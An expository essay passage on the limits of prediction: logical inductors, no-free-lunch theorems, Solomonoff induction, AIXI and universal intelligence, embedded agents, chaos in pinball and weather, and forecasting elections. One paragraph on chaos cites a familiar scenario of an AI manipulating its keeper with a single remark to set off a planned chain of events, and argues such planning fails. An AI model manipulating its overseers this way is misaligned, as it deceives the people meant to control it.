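A logical inductor also predicts halting fairly well. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, consider a list of programs that all halt and that a fast program can write down one after another. The probability that the inductor assigns on day *n* to the *n*th program halting approaches 1 as *n* grows, often long before anyone could have run that program to the end. For a list of programs that never halt, the inductor learns to assign a low probability to their halting within any computable time limit. But it may never become certain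 that they run forever, because for some of them no proof exists, and the inductor always gives their halting a probability above zero.

A logical inductor can also handle self-reference. Suppose a friend with a perfect brain scanner asks you about the claim "At 10 tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you are confident at that time that the claim is true, or that it is false, you will be wrong. Given a sequence of such claims about its own probabilities, a logical inductor assigns probabilities that approach 80%, so close to the threshold that it can't predict which side each one will fall on.

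Panigrahy and Sharan's calibrated system had to abstain in a similar situation because its probability had to match the facts about each program separately. The inductor is instead calibrated over long lists of statements. About 80% of the statements to which it gives a probability of about 80% are true, provided that this proportion converges as the list grows.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its computing time inefficiently and has no way to direct its computation toward particular questions. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is. Even an ideal version would often give calibrated probabilities that don't help find the answer. For example, a reasoner that knows only the hash of a random 4,000-bit string can be perfectly calibrated by giving each bit a 50% chance of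 being 1, but its chance of naming the string is still one in 2⁴⁰⁰⁰.

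## Learning in every possible environment

An agent predicting what a program will do can read the program, but an agent that learns from experience sees only some examples of how the world behaves and has to guess the rest. Several theorems show that no agent can do this well in every possible world. The most famous of them matters least in practice, and mistakes that the agent can't undo and its own limited size are more serious problems.

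### The no-free-lunch theorems

Suppose a forager wants to know which of three kinds of mushroom (red, brown and white) are edible. Each kind is either edible or poisonous, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to label them. Her guidebook lists red as poisonous and brown as edible, but the page on white is missing. Two of the eight labellings fit what she has read, one with white edible and one with white poisonous, so any guess about white is right in only one of them.

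The same thing happens with the other three combinations the guidebook could have given for red and brown. Any rule for guessing is therefore right about white in exactly four of the eight labellings. Guessing that white is like brown scores 50%, and so does guessing the opposite. A guidebook to a million other kinds wouldn't help, because every labelling of those million is compatible with either label for the missing kind.

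David Wolpert proved the general version in 1996. If all labellings count equally, every learner has the same average accuracy on inputs it hasn't seen. In 1997 he and William Macready proved a similar theorem about search, where the aim is to find an input with a high score:

Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

Here *f* is a function that gives every input a score, and both sums run over all possible functions. *a*₁ and *a*₂ are any two search methods, *m* is the number of different inputs each has tried, and *P* is the probability that a method finds the list of scores *d*. The equation means that, across all functions, every method finds high scores equally often, so a method that always heads uphill does no better than one that always heads downhill. People call these results no-free-lunch theorems because a method that beats a rival on some problems must lose to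 it on others by the same total amount.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post from 2014, argues that the theorems are uninteresting because an intelligence only has to do well in most environments. But if all labellings count equally, doing well in most of them is also impossible. With a thousand pages missing from the guidebook, any rule for guessing gets close to 500 right in nearly every labelling. The argument works only if some labellings are much more likely than others.

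### Patterns in the real world

Real environments tend to have more pattern for a learner to find than most possible environments do. Suppose each of 1,000 kinds of mushroom is labelled edible or poisonous, which allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings. There are fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ programs shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one labelling in 10³⁰ is the output of such a program. The rest have hardly any pattern. Among real mushrooms, related species often contain the same toxins, so a short description can cover many kinds at once.

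Micah Goldblum and colleagues made this reply in a 2023 paper, with evidence from neural networks. They found that networks designed for images could also compress the labels of unrelated data, meaning that the labels took up less space when described using the network than when simply listed. They also found that language models tend to generate simple sequences, even with random settings before any training. If most real problems have simple patterns and these networks tend towards simple patterns, that explains why a few designs work on so many problems.

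A preference for simplicity is still an assumption about the world. In *Solomonoff induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg describes a basic lesson of machine learning: every learning method needs assumptions that help in some circumstances and hurt in others. The preference for simplicity seems to hurt very rarely, so the theorems are a poor argument against artificial general intelligence.

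The learner also has to be able to find the pattern. Suppose a mushroom species is edible exactly when the first bit of the SHA-256 hash of a secret 256-bit key followed by the species' Latin name is 0. A short program can compute this rule, but as far as anyone knows, the labels would look like coin tosses to a learner without the key.

A better question in the forum post is whether a broad mind takes more effort to build than an equally powerful specialist. In the post's example, minds have separate scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and a mind's power is the product of the three. Suppose it took equal effort to build minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5). Their powers would be 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so a builder who wanted the most power would choose the specialist. These numbers are invented, and nobody has proved that minds work this way.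 For predictors, however, there is a theorem about the downside of breadth.

### What breadth costs a predictor

A program can run any predictor and print the opposite of each digit it guesses, which makes every guess wrong. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence, even in a world where simpler sequences are more likely. Giving probabilities instead of firm guesses doesn't avoid the failure, because the program can compute which digit the predictor gives the lower probability and print that one.

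The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg proved that any predictor that eventually learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself be at least about *n* bits long. If it were much shorter, the sequence formed by flipping each of its guesses would have a complexity below *n*, and the predictor could never learn that sequence.

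Predictors of roughly this length exist. Some programs of up to *n* bits print digits forever, and others get stuck. The predictor stores the number that print forever, *h*, which takes about *n* bits. To guess the next digit after *k* digits, it runs all the programs side by side until *h* of them have printed *k* + 1 digits. It then copies the next digit from one whose output matches the sequence so far. Once *k* is large enough, only the endless programs get that far, and only those that generate the right sequence still match.

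But there is no general method for finding *h*, since that would require telling which programs get stuck. The predictor exists whether or not anyone can find it, like the small program that stores a secret string. Beyond some value of *n*, it is also impossible to prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. If there were such a proof, a short program could go through all possible proofs, find that one, and print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, but a predictor this general has no short description. Legg puts the limit at an *n* of around 1,000 for reasonable systems of mathematics. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly a matter of experiment.

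The sequences that require a long predictor also take an enormous amount of computation to generate. Legg describes a short predictor that eventually learns every sequence whose *n*th digit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. After seeing *n* digits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, then predicts the next digit with the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the digits so far. It would learn practically any sequence that a real computer could keep generating. But after 100 digits, each prediction takes up to about 2²⁰² steps, or 6 × 10⁶⁰.

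Predictors that are practical to run also take little computation to defeat. If a predictor takes a millisecond per guess, an opponent with a copy of it can run the copy and output the opposite of its guess in barely more than a millisecond.

### Combining all predictors

A learner can combine several predictors instead of picking one in advance. It gives each predictor *i* a starting weight *w*(*i*), with weights that add up to at most 1, and predicts with the weighted average of their probabilities. After each digit, it multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to that digit, then rescales the weights.

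To compare predictors, Sterkenburg uses a loss of −log₂ *p* for each digit, where *p* is the probability that the predictor gave to the digit that appeared. The loss is 0 for a correct prediction made with certainty and 1 bit for a probability of 50%. On every sequence, and for every predictor *i* in the mixture, the total losses satisfy

*L*(mixture) ≤ *L*(*i*) + log₂(1/*w*(*i*)).

The proof takes one line. The mixture's probability for a whole sequence is a sum, and one of its terms is *w*(*i*) times predictor *i*'s probability for that sequence. The sum can't be smaller than that term, and taking logarithms turns the factor *w*(*i*) into an added constant.

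For example, suppose one predictor in the mixture is always certain and always right, and has a starting weight of 2⁻⁴⁰. Then the mixture's total loss never exceeds 40 bits, however long the sequence is. The mixture loses at least 1 bit each time it gives the correct digit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 40 times. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because the guarantee is relative to the predictors in the mixture. If they all do badly, the mixture may do badly too.

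The next step is to put all computable predictors into the mixture. The result learns every computable sequence, but it isn't computable, because building it requires a list of exactly those programs that always give an answer, and no program can produce this list. Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin avoided the need for the list by also including programs that may never give an answer. A computer can approximate the predictions of their mixture better and better, but it can't determine how close it has come. Sterkenburg points out that anyone using this method would have to stop approximating at some point and predict. If a program determines when to stop, the procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, so there is some computable sequence it fails to learn.

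Solomonoff's mixture gives larger weights to shorter programs, but it learns every computable sequence because every computable predictor has *some* weight, which would be true with quite different weights. Sterkenburg therefore doubts the common view that the mixture justifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. The weights do, however, affect how many mistakes the mixture may make while learning. In the example above, a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ would allow 4,000 mistakes instead of 40.

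### Legg and Hutter's measure

A predictor only watches, but most agents also act, and their actions affect what happens next. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a single score for how well an agent does in all computable environments:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, treated as a rule that takes everything it has seen, done and received so far and chooses its next action, possibly at random.
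- *μ* is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.
- *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. It includes environments that involve chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities.
- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of its shortest description on a fixed reference machine. Every extra bit halves the weight 2^(−*K*(*μ*)).
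- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.

The result Υ (a capital upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. It is higher for agents that do well in many environments, and simple environments count more than complex ones. Suppose two agents each earn reward in only one environment. An agent that earns the full reward in a 100-bit environment scores 2⁻¹⁰⁰, while one that earns half the reward in a 10-bit environment scores 2⁻¹¹, which is 2⁸⁹ times as much.

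By this measure, Deep Blue scores lower than a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. The basic learner misses many easy patterns, though. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting earns a small reward at once. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns over five times as much as two turns of rest. An agent that looks two steps ahead climbs, so it scores higher here than an agent that looks only one step ahead and rests.

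### AIXI and its computable relative

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents as a mathematical definition of AI. He observes that unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play chess perfectly but would still leave open what it means to drive a car well. AIXI treats every such problem as one of earning reward in an unknown environment. At each step it looks for the plan *p* that makes

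Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*q*)) × *V*(*p*, *q*)

as large as possible. The sum runs over every program *q* that could be the environment, meaning that *q* would have produced exactly what AIXI has observed in response to its past actions. *ℓ*(*q*) is the length of the program in bits, and *V*(*p*, *q*) is the reward that the plan would earn from now until some chosen final step if *q* were the environment. A plan includes a response to every possible observation. AIXI takes the first action in the best plan, sees what happens, and does the calculation again.

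In a simplified example, AIXI faces a machine with a red lever and a blue lever, and only two programs fit the history so far. In a 10-bit program only the red lever gives a reward, and in a 12-bit program only the blue one does. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹², a ratio of four to one, so AIXI pulls the red lever. If that gives no reward, the 10-bit program no longer fits, and AIXI switches to blue. AIXI needs no separate rule for when to experiment, because it experiments whenever the information seems likely to lead to enough reward later.

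No program can do AIXI's full calculation. It covers infinitely many candidate programs, and one that has produced no output yet may be about to print the right observation or may be stuck forever. Telling these two cases apart for every program would solve the halting problem.

Hutter therefore designed a computable version, AIXI*tl*. It considers only programs that have at most *l* bits and take at most *t* steps per action. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn, and AIXI*tl* keeps only those with a proof that they never overestimate. It then takes the action chosen by the program with the highest estimate. In this sense it does at least as well as any program within the same limits whose estimates have such a proof.

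The computation takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps per action, on top of an initial search for proofs. If *l* is 400 bits, about 10¹²⁰ programs have to run before every action. Lloyd estimates that the universe could have performed about that many operations in its whole history. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built a practical approximation for a much narrower class of environments, and it learned to play simple games such as noughts and crosses and a version of Pac-Man. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict internet text also approximates universal prediction, within the limits of the model's resources. They don't claim that this settles how far current methods can go.

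### Two doors

AIXI has the highest average score, but this doesn't mean it does well in every environment. Hutter shows why with an example he calls HeavenHell. An agent's first action is to choose one of two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a reward of 0 at every later step, with no way back. The two possible environments differ only in which door is the good one, and the agent can't tell them apart before it chooses.

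An agent that takes the left door gets the maximum in one environment and nothing in the other, and taking the right door reverses this. Tossing a coin gives half the maximum on average in both. So no agent, computable or not, comes close to the maximum in both environments. More thinking wouldn't help, because the agent can only get the information it needs by making the choice.

A learner that only predicts can't get trapped like this, because its predictions don't affect the sequence. If it expects a 0 and sees a 1, it can use what it has learned to predict the rest. Hutter's results for agents are also stronger where mistakes are reversible. If some agent can approach the best possible average reward in every environment of a given class, then a version of AIXI whose mixture contains only that class can too. Such classes include repeated games and many environments in which the agent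 can always get back to where it was.

Acting can also make learning much slower. Suppose a lock has one correct 40-bit code and gives no hints. A prediction mixture that gives the right answer a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰ makes at most 40 mistakes, because it learns from each digit it sees. An agent at the lock may need about a trillion attempts, because each failure rules out only one code. Hutter uses a similar example to show that, for an agent, a bound on mistakes that depends only on the environment's complexity *K* can't be much better than 2^*K*.

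The evidence in HeavenHell favours neither door, but in other environments it can favour the wrong action. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers "yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player has worked this out and answers "yes", but this time the questioner shoots her. A player who had not noticed the pattern might have answered "no" and survived. Legg and Hutter use the game to argue that an intelligent action is the one most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, whatever the outcome.

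Hutter likewise thinks it unfair to blame an agent too much for a single wrong decision when it had too little information to choose correctly. If we count wrong decisions instead of lost rewards, an agent behind the bad door has made only one. This is a sensible way to judge the agent's intelligence, but the agent is still stuck in the room.

Even an agent that knows its environment completely may have no best plan. In another of Hutter's examples, *s* days of work in a row entitle an agent to *s*² days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. An agent with 110 days to live should work for 10 and rest for 100. But an agent that lives forever can always get a longer holiday by working one more day, and if it always does so, it works forever and gets no reward. Since no plan is best, the agent has not failed at a well-posed problem.

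### A bad starting point

The weights in AIXI's calculation depend on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure program length. For prediction, a bad choice of language does only limited harm. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through an interpreter, so switching languages adds at most the interpreter's length to the bound on mistakes. A bad choice might allow 5,040 mistakes instead of 40, but the learner still eventually stops making them.

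Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that AIXI has no such protection. Suppose the language has a very short program for a world in which leaving the room ends all reward. AIXI then starts out nearly certain that it is in that world. As long as staying brings a little reward, it stays, so it never makes the observation that would correct the belief. Leike and Hutter proved that for any behaviour a program can produce, there is a language, or reference machine, that makes AIXI behave that way for as long as the expected reward stays above some tiny amount.

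The same problem affects the universal intelligence score, which depends on the same weights. With a suitable reference machine, almost any computable agent can score close to the maximum, and an AIXI built for a different machine can score close to the minimum. Hutter proved in 2002 that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter found that this is true of every agent, including one that never does anything. For any agent, some environment gives high reward for acting exactly as that agent does and none after the first deviation, so no agent that behaves differently can match it in every environment.

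Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest that one remedy might be to collect as much data as possible from sources of interest and train an approximately universal predictor on it. That seems sensible, since an agent with more relevant experience depends less on its initial weights, but it requires someone else to have gathered that experience safely.

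Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI may fail to become optimal even in the long run, because it can stop exploring too early. An agent could avoid this by exploring forever. But in 2021 Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter proved that, under a further assumption about its environment, any agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment will almost certainly be destroyed or incapacitated, because it eventually tries dangerous actions too.

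### A learner inside its world

In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are two separate machines, each with a memory the other can't reach. The environment can withhold reward from AIXI, but it can't damage AIXI's memory or slow its thinking. AIXI also considers only computable environments, and because AIXI itself isn't computable, none of those environments contains it. Genewein and colleagues report that Alexander Meulemans and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with a theory in which an agent can consider environments that contain itself and other universal agents.

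An embedded agent also has to fit inside its world. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models this with environments like Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. At each step, a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own colour and the colours of its eight neighbours. This simple rule is enough for patterns of cells to carry out any computation. An agent in such a world is a finite patch of the grid that receives input from the cells around it and follows the same rule as the rest of the grid.

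Such an agent has only finitely many internal states, so there is always some behaviour that it can't produce. For example, a simple program with unlimited memory can print a 1, then one 0, then a 1, then two 0s, and so on, adding one more 0 each time. An agent that gets no help from its surroundings can't do this forever, because the count eventually outgrows its memory. In practice this limit can be far off, since an 80-bit counter printing a billion digits a second would last far longer than the present age of the universe. A larger agent can do more, but every finite agent has some limit of this kind.

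Lewandowski and colleagues use this to argue that an embedded agent should keep learning. An agent with enough memory for everything could in principle find the best solution and stop. An agent in a world that is too big for it may do better by continually replacing what it knows with whatever is useful now. To measure how well an agent does this, they define its interactivity as

*K*(future behaviour) − *K*(future behaviour, given past behaviour),

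where *K* is again the length of the shortest program, and behaviour includes both what the agent does and what it observes. An agent stuck in a dull routine scores low because its future is simple. If it behaves completely at random, it also scores low, because its past is no help in predicting its future. A high score needs behaviour that is complicated and yet follows from experience, and the highest score an agent can reach depends on its size.

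Since nobody can compute *K* in general, the researchers replaced it with the errors of a predictor inside the agent. Their practical score is how much smaller these errors are than those of a frozen copy that no longer learns. They ran a small test on agents that observed only their own actions. Agents controlled by networks whose layers only multiply and add kept up a high score, and deeper networks did better. The score of a more flexible kind of network collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable pattern.

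The researchers also prove that an agent that seeks interactivity does worse than it could if it stops learning. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a predictor that has stopped learning makes the same errors as its frozen copy and scores zero. The proof doesn't show that every embedded agent must keep learning, whatever its goal. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees has nothing more to learn as long as the room stays the same. The argument is more persuasive for an agent with wider aims, because the world beyond the room keeps changing and the agent can't store all of it.

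## Forecasting weather and human events

However much memory an agent has, it can store only what it has measured, and no measurement is exact. Small errors often matter little. Someone who measures a train's speed 1% too high will predict a travel time about 1% too short. In a chaotic system, however, a small error grows exponentially until the forecast is no better than a guess. The same rough measurement fits many different futures, and thinking harder doesn't reveal which one will happen.

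### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives a numerical example. A ball moves without friction among three disks of radius *R* = 2 cm, separated by gaps *L* of at least 5 cm. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance *d* when it reaches a disk. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets a surface that is tilted differently from the expected one, by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles this, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time it reaches the next disk, the error has grown to at least

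*L* × 2*d*/*R* = 5*d*.

Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5, so after *N* bounces it is at least 5ᴺ × *d*. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows like this:

| Bounces | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm |

After twelve bounces the error is larger than a disk's radius, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of a disk may miss it. A player who can aim the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for about three bounces, and aiming a million times more precisely adds only eight or nine more.

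AI Impacts concludes that no intelligence could predict more than twelve bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from measuring the ball's position more finely than an atom's width without making its speed uncertain. This overstates the principle's effect on something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, quantum uncertainty becomes important only at around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would allow about 22 bounces. But heat constantly jiggles the atoms in the ball and the disks, so twelve is a reasonable estimate for a real table. Either way, a superintelligence would soon reach the limit, even though the game involves only school geometry.

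### Where the two-week limit comes from

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe, and could therefore see the whole future. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) reply that even if an intelligence with exact knowledge of the present could predict the future exactly, one with approximate knowledge couldn't predict a chaotic system even roughly for long. Their main example is the weather. They write that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere are less accurate than a guess based on the usual weather for the place and season.

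The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better instruments cannot keep extending weather forecasts as they can pinball forecasts, because errors grow fastest in the atmosphere's smallest motions. In the model in his paper *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), individual cumulus clouds are predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days, and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

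To see why this produces a fixed limit, suppose errors take 8 days to spread from storms to the largest weather patterns, 4 days to reach storms from the next smaller scale, 2 days to reach that scale from the one below it, and so on, halving each time. The total, 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + …, never exceeds 16 days. Measuring smaller and smaller gusts would extend the forecast by less and less, and never past day 16, however precise the measurements.

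Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, estimated that even with perfect knowledge of the large-scale weather, unmeasured small motions would produce errors of about one degree and one metre per second within a day or so. These errors would then double every three days. If the doubling continued, a one-degree error on day 1 would be 16 degrees by day 13, though in practice growth slows as the error approaches that of a random guess. Lorenz concluded that weather forecasting had an absolute limit of "a few weeks".

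The more precise figure of two weeks comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though it is often credited to Lorenz. They found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* also quotes an estimate from the 1960s of "perhaps three weeks", and compares the two-week limit to Moore's law, since both are reasonable extrapolations from early results rather than laws of physics. Later simulations put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. So there are good reasons to expect a limit of a few weeks, but nobody has proved one, and its exact length is uncertain.

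### Thirty-day forecasts made after the event

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the limit using GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that learned from decades of past weather. GraphCast takes in the state of the atmosphere and outputs its state six hours later, and feeding the output back in extends the forecast. A computer can also work backwards through the network to find how changing each starting value would affect the error days later. They used this as follows:

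1. Take the best available reconstruction of the atmosphere on a past date and run a forecast from it.
2. Compare the forecast with what the weather then did.
3. Adjust the starting values slightly to reduce the error.
4. Repeat this many times, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer ones.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The adjustments reduced the error on day 10 by 86% on average and at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, fitted over 32 days, the predicted pressure patterns passed a common test of useful skill until day 27.5.

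But nobody could have issued these forecasts in advance, because step 2 requires data on the later weather. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way of finding the starting values in real time. The values also have to be extremely precise. For windows beyond 14 days, about seven significant digits were too few, so the researchers switched to about sixteen, which is far more precise than any weather station's measurements of wind or humidity.

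If the fitted values were closer to the true state of the atmosphere, they might still be evidence that it is more predictable than Lorenz thought. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave them to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its error on day 4 fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference, but some of the adjustments had probably compensated for GraphCast's faults.

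Their next study makes the 30-day result look weaker. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting values fixed and adjusted GraphCast to suit each known outcome. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting values and 80% for adjusting both. Even a correction with 1,536 adjustable numbers, in a model with about 37 million, cut the day-10 error by 71%. A close fit therefore doesn't show that the original starting values were wrong. The researchers now doubt their earlier reading of the 30-day result because they can't separate real correction from overfitting (matching the quirks of one known outcome).

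### AI models that lack the butterfly effect

Another reason for doubt is that GraphCast does not reproduce the butterfly effect in the strict sense, the rapid growth of small-scale differences that is the reason to expect a fixed limit. In detailed physics-based simulations, even a tiny difference between two starting states grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In GraphCast, such a difference doubles about once a day, without the initial burst.

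Other AI weather models seem to have the same gap. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models that produce many possible forecasts at once. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones, but the models poorly reproduced the fast early growth of the smallest errors. The test used only one starting date. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models for a simulated year and found that the stable ones remove noise added to their inputs. This makes those models poorly suited to showing whether small disturbances matter.

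Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the gap to the training data, which leaves out small and fast motions. They tested this on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast well and had no butterfly effect. Those trained on all the variables at the finest time spacing showed something much like a butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

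Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. Errors grow much faster in the version that moves one hour at a time, and its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days, although part of that drop may come from taking 24 times as many steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the coarser models learn how small motions affect large ones on average, without picking up the errors those small motions introduce.

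Vonich and Hakim suggested a different explanation in their first study. Their fitted forecasts matched the real atmosphere for weeks, so perhaps small errors barely affect large patterns and the AI models' insensitivity to them is realistic. That remains possible, but the match is weak evidence because the forecasts were fitted to the same weather. A forecast of future weather, made from ordinary measurements, that still had skill on day 25 would be much stronger evidence.

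Much about the weather can still be predicted beyond the limit on daily forecasts. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer there than January. Lorenz pointed out that slow influences such as sea temperature may make seasonal averages partly predictable, and that anyone can accurately forecast that the next ice age won't have started a century from now. Heninger and Johnson add, however, that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves change unpredictably.

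### Elections, wars and other human events

Human behaviour may be chaotic too. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions, though nobody knows whether the whole brain amplifies atomic-scale differences into different decisions. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to a familiar story in which an AI makes one remark to its keeper, the remark changes his tone of voice with the next person he meets, and a chain of events follows exactly as the AI planned. If errors grow at each step, no AI could plan such a chain.

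Forecasts can also be badly wrong when the system is not chaotic. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year, and warn that uncertainty increases very quickly under exponential growth. If the true rate were eightfold, a ten-year forecast based on their estimate would be about nine times too high.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasting geopolitical events such as elections has a high irreducible error, which even the best forecaster can't eliminate. They argue that skilled humans are already close to that minimum, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly those working in teams with simple software.

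A common way to score forecasts makes the claim precise. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the best probability that anyone could work out from the available information is *q*, then the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

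The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. For an event with a 70% chance, even a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, while someone who forecasts 60% expects 0.22. So the best possible forecaster may appear only slightly better than a decent one.

The irreducible error also depends on what the forecaster knows. The public may give a merger even odds when the two chief executives already know it will happen. Reading more local newspapers, or noticing a relevant court filing, can lower this error even for an agent whose judgement is no better than its rivals'. An AI that reads very quickly could in this way beat people who were forecasting almost as well as their information allowed.

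Nobody can observe *q* for a single election, so nobody knows how close people are to the floor. But the floor can't be higher than a score that someone reliably achieves. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best language model it had tested. If the superforecasters were at the floor, that gap would mean the model's probabilities were typically about 14 percentage points from the ideal ones. The superforecasters might have been just as far from the ideal, and we couldn't tell from the scores alone.

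AI systems have improved since then. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a seasonal cup in which hundreds of people predict several dozen events over a few months. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025, and in 2026 an AI system won one of the cups. This is evidence that AI systems can match skilled individuals, but finishing first doesn't show that a system is much better than they are. With so many entrants and so few questions, the winner usually needs some luck. The scoring also rewards forecasting every question early and keeping the answers up to date, which is easier for a program than for a person.

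Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about trained people, especially in teams, so the result of one cup doesn't refute it. It would be refuted if AI systems consistently beat the combined forecasts of the best humans on the same questions, with access to the same information. If the AI systems' lead stayed small as they improved in other ways, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about who forecasts best but right that there is little room to forecast better than skilled humans.

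### Controlling what one can't predict

An agent often doesn't need to predict everything that leads to the outcome it cares about. AI Impacts notes that professional pinball players mostly keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table. They catch it on a flipper and then send it up a chosen ramp, which scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. AI Impacts takes this as a sign of how chaos limits skill, but a commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that control usually means avoiding chaotic situations. Another commenter, on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, expects a capable AI to choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events.

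Frequent correction can work even in the chaotic part. Suppose a machine could measure the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and nudge it back on course. The error would grow to about half a millimetre before the next correction. The machine could keep the ball among the disks indefinitely without predicting more than one bounce ahead. It would need to measure and push faster than errors grow, with enough force and accuracy to correct them.

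In human affairs, an agent can sometimes weaken the process that amplifies small events. A rumour can start a bank run, because each person who withdraws money gives others a reason to do the same. Nobody can reliably predict which rumour will do this. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. The government then guaranteed deposits up to a limit, so most savers no longer had a reason to withdraw their money before others did. In 1934, the first year of this insurance, only nine insured banks failed. Many weak banks had already closed, so insurance doesn't explain the whole drop, but it removed much of the danger without anyone forecasting a panic.

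Hurricanes have been much harder to control. From 1962 to 1983, the US government ran Project Stormfury, which tried to weaken them by dropping silver iodide into their clouds to freeze supercooled water and disrupt the ring of strongest winds. Winds fell by 10% to 30% on half of the days when aircraft did this. Researchers later found that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for the method to work well, and that untreated storms often go through the same changes. It took years to discover this because nobody could predict what each storm would have done if left alone.

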